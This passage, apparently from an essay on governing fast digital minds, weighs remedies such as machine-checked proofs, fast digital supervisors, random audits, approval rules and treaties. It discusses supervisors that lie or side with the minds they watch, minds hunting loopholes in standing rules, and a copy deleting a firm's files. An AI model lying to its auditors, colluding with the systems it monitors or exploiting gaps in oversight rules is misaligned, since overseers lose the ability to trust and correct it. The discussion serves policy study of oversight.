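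Where this kind of checking works, it solves both problems. The checker can run as fast as the hardware allows, and people have to read only the statement, however much work lies behind it. Competitors are also fairly unlikely to drop it, because half an hour of computing costs little. Writing work in a form that a computer can check takes more effort. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The core had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. The project took about 20 person-years, though fast minds could do that work much sooner.

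Writing the statement is the harder problem. Suppose the partner at the law firm wants to check a lease the copy drafted. A program can confirm that the rent adds up and that the lease defines every special term it uses, but not that the lease is reasonable, because no one has an exact definition of a reasonable lease and judges settle doubtful clauses case by case.

Political decisions are even less exact. A minister might ask for a tax reform that raises £10 billion and leaves no poor household worse off. A computer could check the arithmetic, but the amount raised depends on how millions of people respond. Political parties also disagree about who is poor and what counts as worse off, and much of politics consists of such disputes about what the requirements should be.

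A flawed statement of what must be proved is dangerous because a checker will approve anything that satisfies it. For example, the original seL4 proof did not cover how long operations take, so it couldn't rule out attackers working out secrets from a processor's timing.

Some work is easier to refute than to prove correct. Torres reports that when the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, readers using AI models reported problems within hours. One real mistake can invalidate a proof, so people can check a reported mistake without reading the rest. But if the AI finds nothing, they have to decide how much to trust its search.

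### Fast delegates

People could also put other fast minds in charge of supervision. In the earlier example, skimming the work of 100 minds at k = 1,000 took 10,000 people and cost $500,000 an hour. Ten digital supervisors, each running at k = 1,000 and skimming 1,000 times as fast as a person, could do the job for $20,000 an hour and step in within milliseconds. Each one-page daily summary they sent the partner would cover about 270 years of work.

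She would have to trust whoever wrote that page. A second supervisor could check the first, but someone would have to check the second. Several supervisors help only if they fail for different reasons. If each of three has a 10 per cent chance of missing a theft, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 per cent. If they are copies of one person, that chance could be close to 10 per cent, since whatever fools one will probably fool the others.

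People could audit the supervisors by replaying random hours of their work at human speed. Suppose a supervisor lies in 1 per cent of its hours, and an auditor who always recognizes a lie checks eight random hours of its work each day. The auditor has a 91 per cent chance of catching the supervisor within 30 days, but by then it has been lying on and off for 82 years of its own time. Random audits would therefore work best as a deterrent, and only against minds that cared about being caught.

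AI companies already use a simple version of this remedy when they have one model check another's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing AI to get worse as models improve. He says developers might, for example, have to build a successor to these monitors before crossing his proposed limit.

One reason to use emulated humans as supervisors is that they start out with human values, and people can choose someone they know. However, a supervisor at k = 1,000 could come to side with the minds it supervised, because it would spend centuries among them and rarely hear from its employers. Foreign ministries move diplomats every few years partly to prevent this, but at this speed a three-year posting would last only 26 hours for the employers.

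A government could avoid the drift by repeatedly starting fresh copies from the original scan. It would brief each copy, let it work for a week of its own time, which would take ten minutes of human time, and then replace it. No copy would have more than a week of experience beyond that of the person the public chose. But each copy would know only what the briefing added to the scanned person's memories, so whoever wrote the briefings would have great influence over it. The government would also have to look after more than 50,000 retired copies a year or end their lives.

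Elected officials are a harder case. If voters elect an emulated minister who runs at 1,000 times human speed, she will experience a thousand years during her first year in office. By the end of that year, she may have changed her mind about everything she promised, and she will be remembering the voters' lives across a thousand years of her own experience.

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and shouldn't sacrifice it to their opinion. If Burke was right, the minister could break her promises and still represent the voters, as long as she was trying to serve their interests. But they chose her because they knew something about her judgement, and after she has lived another thousand years they no longer do. Bristol's voters could correct their choice, since they had turned against Burke by 1780 and he gave up the seat. The minister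 would live through those six years in just over two days, and voters with a four-year wait until the next election would have to put up with 4,000 years of her decisions. She could represent them in Burke's sense only if she worked in short bursts and spent most of her term paused or running slowly.

Fast digital supervisors acting for humans survive competition better than speed limits because they hardly slow anyone down. The danger is that companies would choose lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. Digital supervisors would need to answer to someone other than the company they supervised.

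### Deciding in advance

American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Regulators chose these numbers in advance, so nobody has to decide whether to stop trading during a crash. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. A 15-minute pause would last about ten days for a mind at k = 1,000, but it would still give people time they would not otherwise have.

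Similar rules could govern fast minds between human decisions. The law firm could let the copy draft letters freely but require approval for payments above $1,000. It could also make every deletion wait 24 hours, which would give the partner an extra day to stop the copy from deleting the firm's files without slowing the copy's thinking. Delaying only irreversible actions holds up much less work than delaying everything.

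A rule that makes a digital mind wait for human approval needs an enforcer that the mind can't alter. For example, a bank that holds every transfer for two days gives better protection than a digital mind's promise to wait. The rule must also specify what happens when no human answers in time. Stopping is the right default for a mind that wants to delete files, but it could be disastrous for one that controls a power grid.

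Lawmakers would have to write the rules early because political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Bostrom and Shulman also think that institutions able to regulate dangerous AI inventions may need to exist early in the transition, or even before it.

The main weakness of standing rules is that nobody can foresee everything. If people reviewed the rules once a year, a mind at k = 1,000 would live under each version for 1,000 subjective years, longer than the time since Magna Carta. Much of what the rules covered might have disappeared by then. The mind would also have plenty of time to look for loopholes, and would find in 18 days one that would take a human tax lawyer 50 years.

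A list of forbidden actions leaves every loophole open until someone notices it. A list of permitted actions is safer because anything new has to wait for human approval, but in a fast-changing society almost everything would soon be new. Requests would pile up, and people would be back to making decisions one at a time.

### Speeding people up

If people could think as fast as digital minds, they wouldn't need special protection from the minds' speed. Brain interfaces are unlikely to make people think that fast, because they carry signals between a brain and a computer but don't make neurons react any faster. Even an interface that output thoughts perfectly would save most people little time. People seem to think at about 10 bits per second, and a good typist already types at about that rate.

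An interface might instead let a computer do part of the thinking. Hutter objects that the biological part would then become superfluous, and the bottleneck formula shows why. If the computer ran at k = 1,000, the whole person could be 500 times as fast as before only if the brain did just a thousandth of the work. Removing the brain would then double the person's speed and change very little else, so anyone under pressure to keep up would have a reason to remove it.

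Emulation takes that step at once. If the scan leaves the partner's brain intact, she is still slow and has one more fast mind to supervise, though it is a copy of her own. If the scan destroys her brain, she has kept up only if she and the copy are the same person. At $2 for an hour of thought, running at k = 1,000 would cost $17.5 million per calendar year, so most people could not afford it until computing became far cheaper.

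Competition would encourage people to become digital emulations, as in Karnofsky's sketch of a job offer that requires working at digital speed. But this remedy protects people by turning them into fast minds. Anyone who stayed biological would depend on the emulated people to look after their interests, and would find them as hard to check as any other delegate.

### Delay, volume and competition

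The table compares the remedies, treating each kind of speed limit separately.

| Remedy | Helps with delay? | Helps with volume? | Survives competition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on k | Yes | No | Only with inspections everywhere |
| Cap on electricity | No | Yes, until chips improve | Only with inspections everywhere |
| Required stops | Yes | Yes, if people review everything | Poorly |
| Waits before using new AI models for research | Yes, between generations | No | Short waits might, long ones need an agreement |
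| Cheap checks | Yes, for exact goals | Yes, for exact goals | Well |
| Fast delegates | Yes | Yes | Well, but firms will prefer lenient ones |
| Standing rules | Yes, for foreseen dangers | Partly | Well if they delay only a few actions |
| Speeding people up | Only for those who speed up | Only if enough people do | Very well |

Competition between firms is easier to deal with than competition between states, because a government can impose the same limit on every firm in its country, while no one can impose a limit on every government. When all the firms in a country face the same limit, none of them loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying it.

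Governments have sometimes accepted limits that they could check from outside. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. Satellites can see the buildings and power lines of large data centres, but the speed of each mind inside, like an underground test, is harder to check from outside. A treaty on chips and electricity would therefore be easier to verify than one on speed, but it would limit only the total amount of thinking. Each country would still have to deal with delay through its own rules and delegates.
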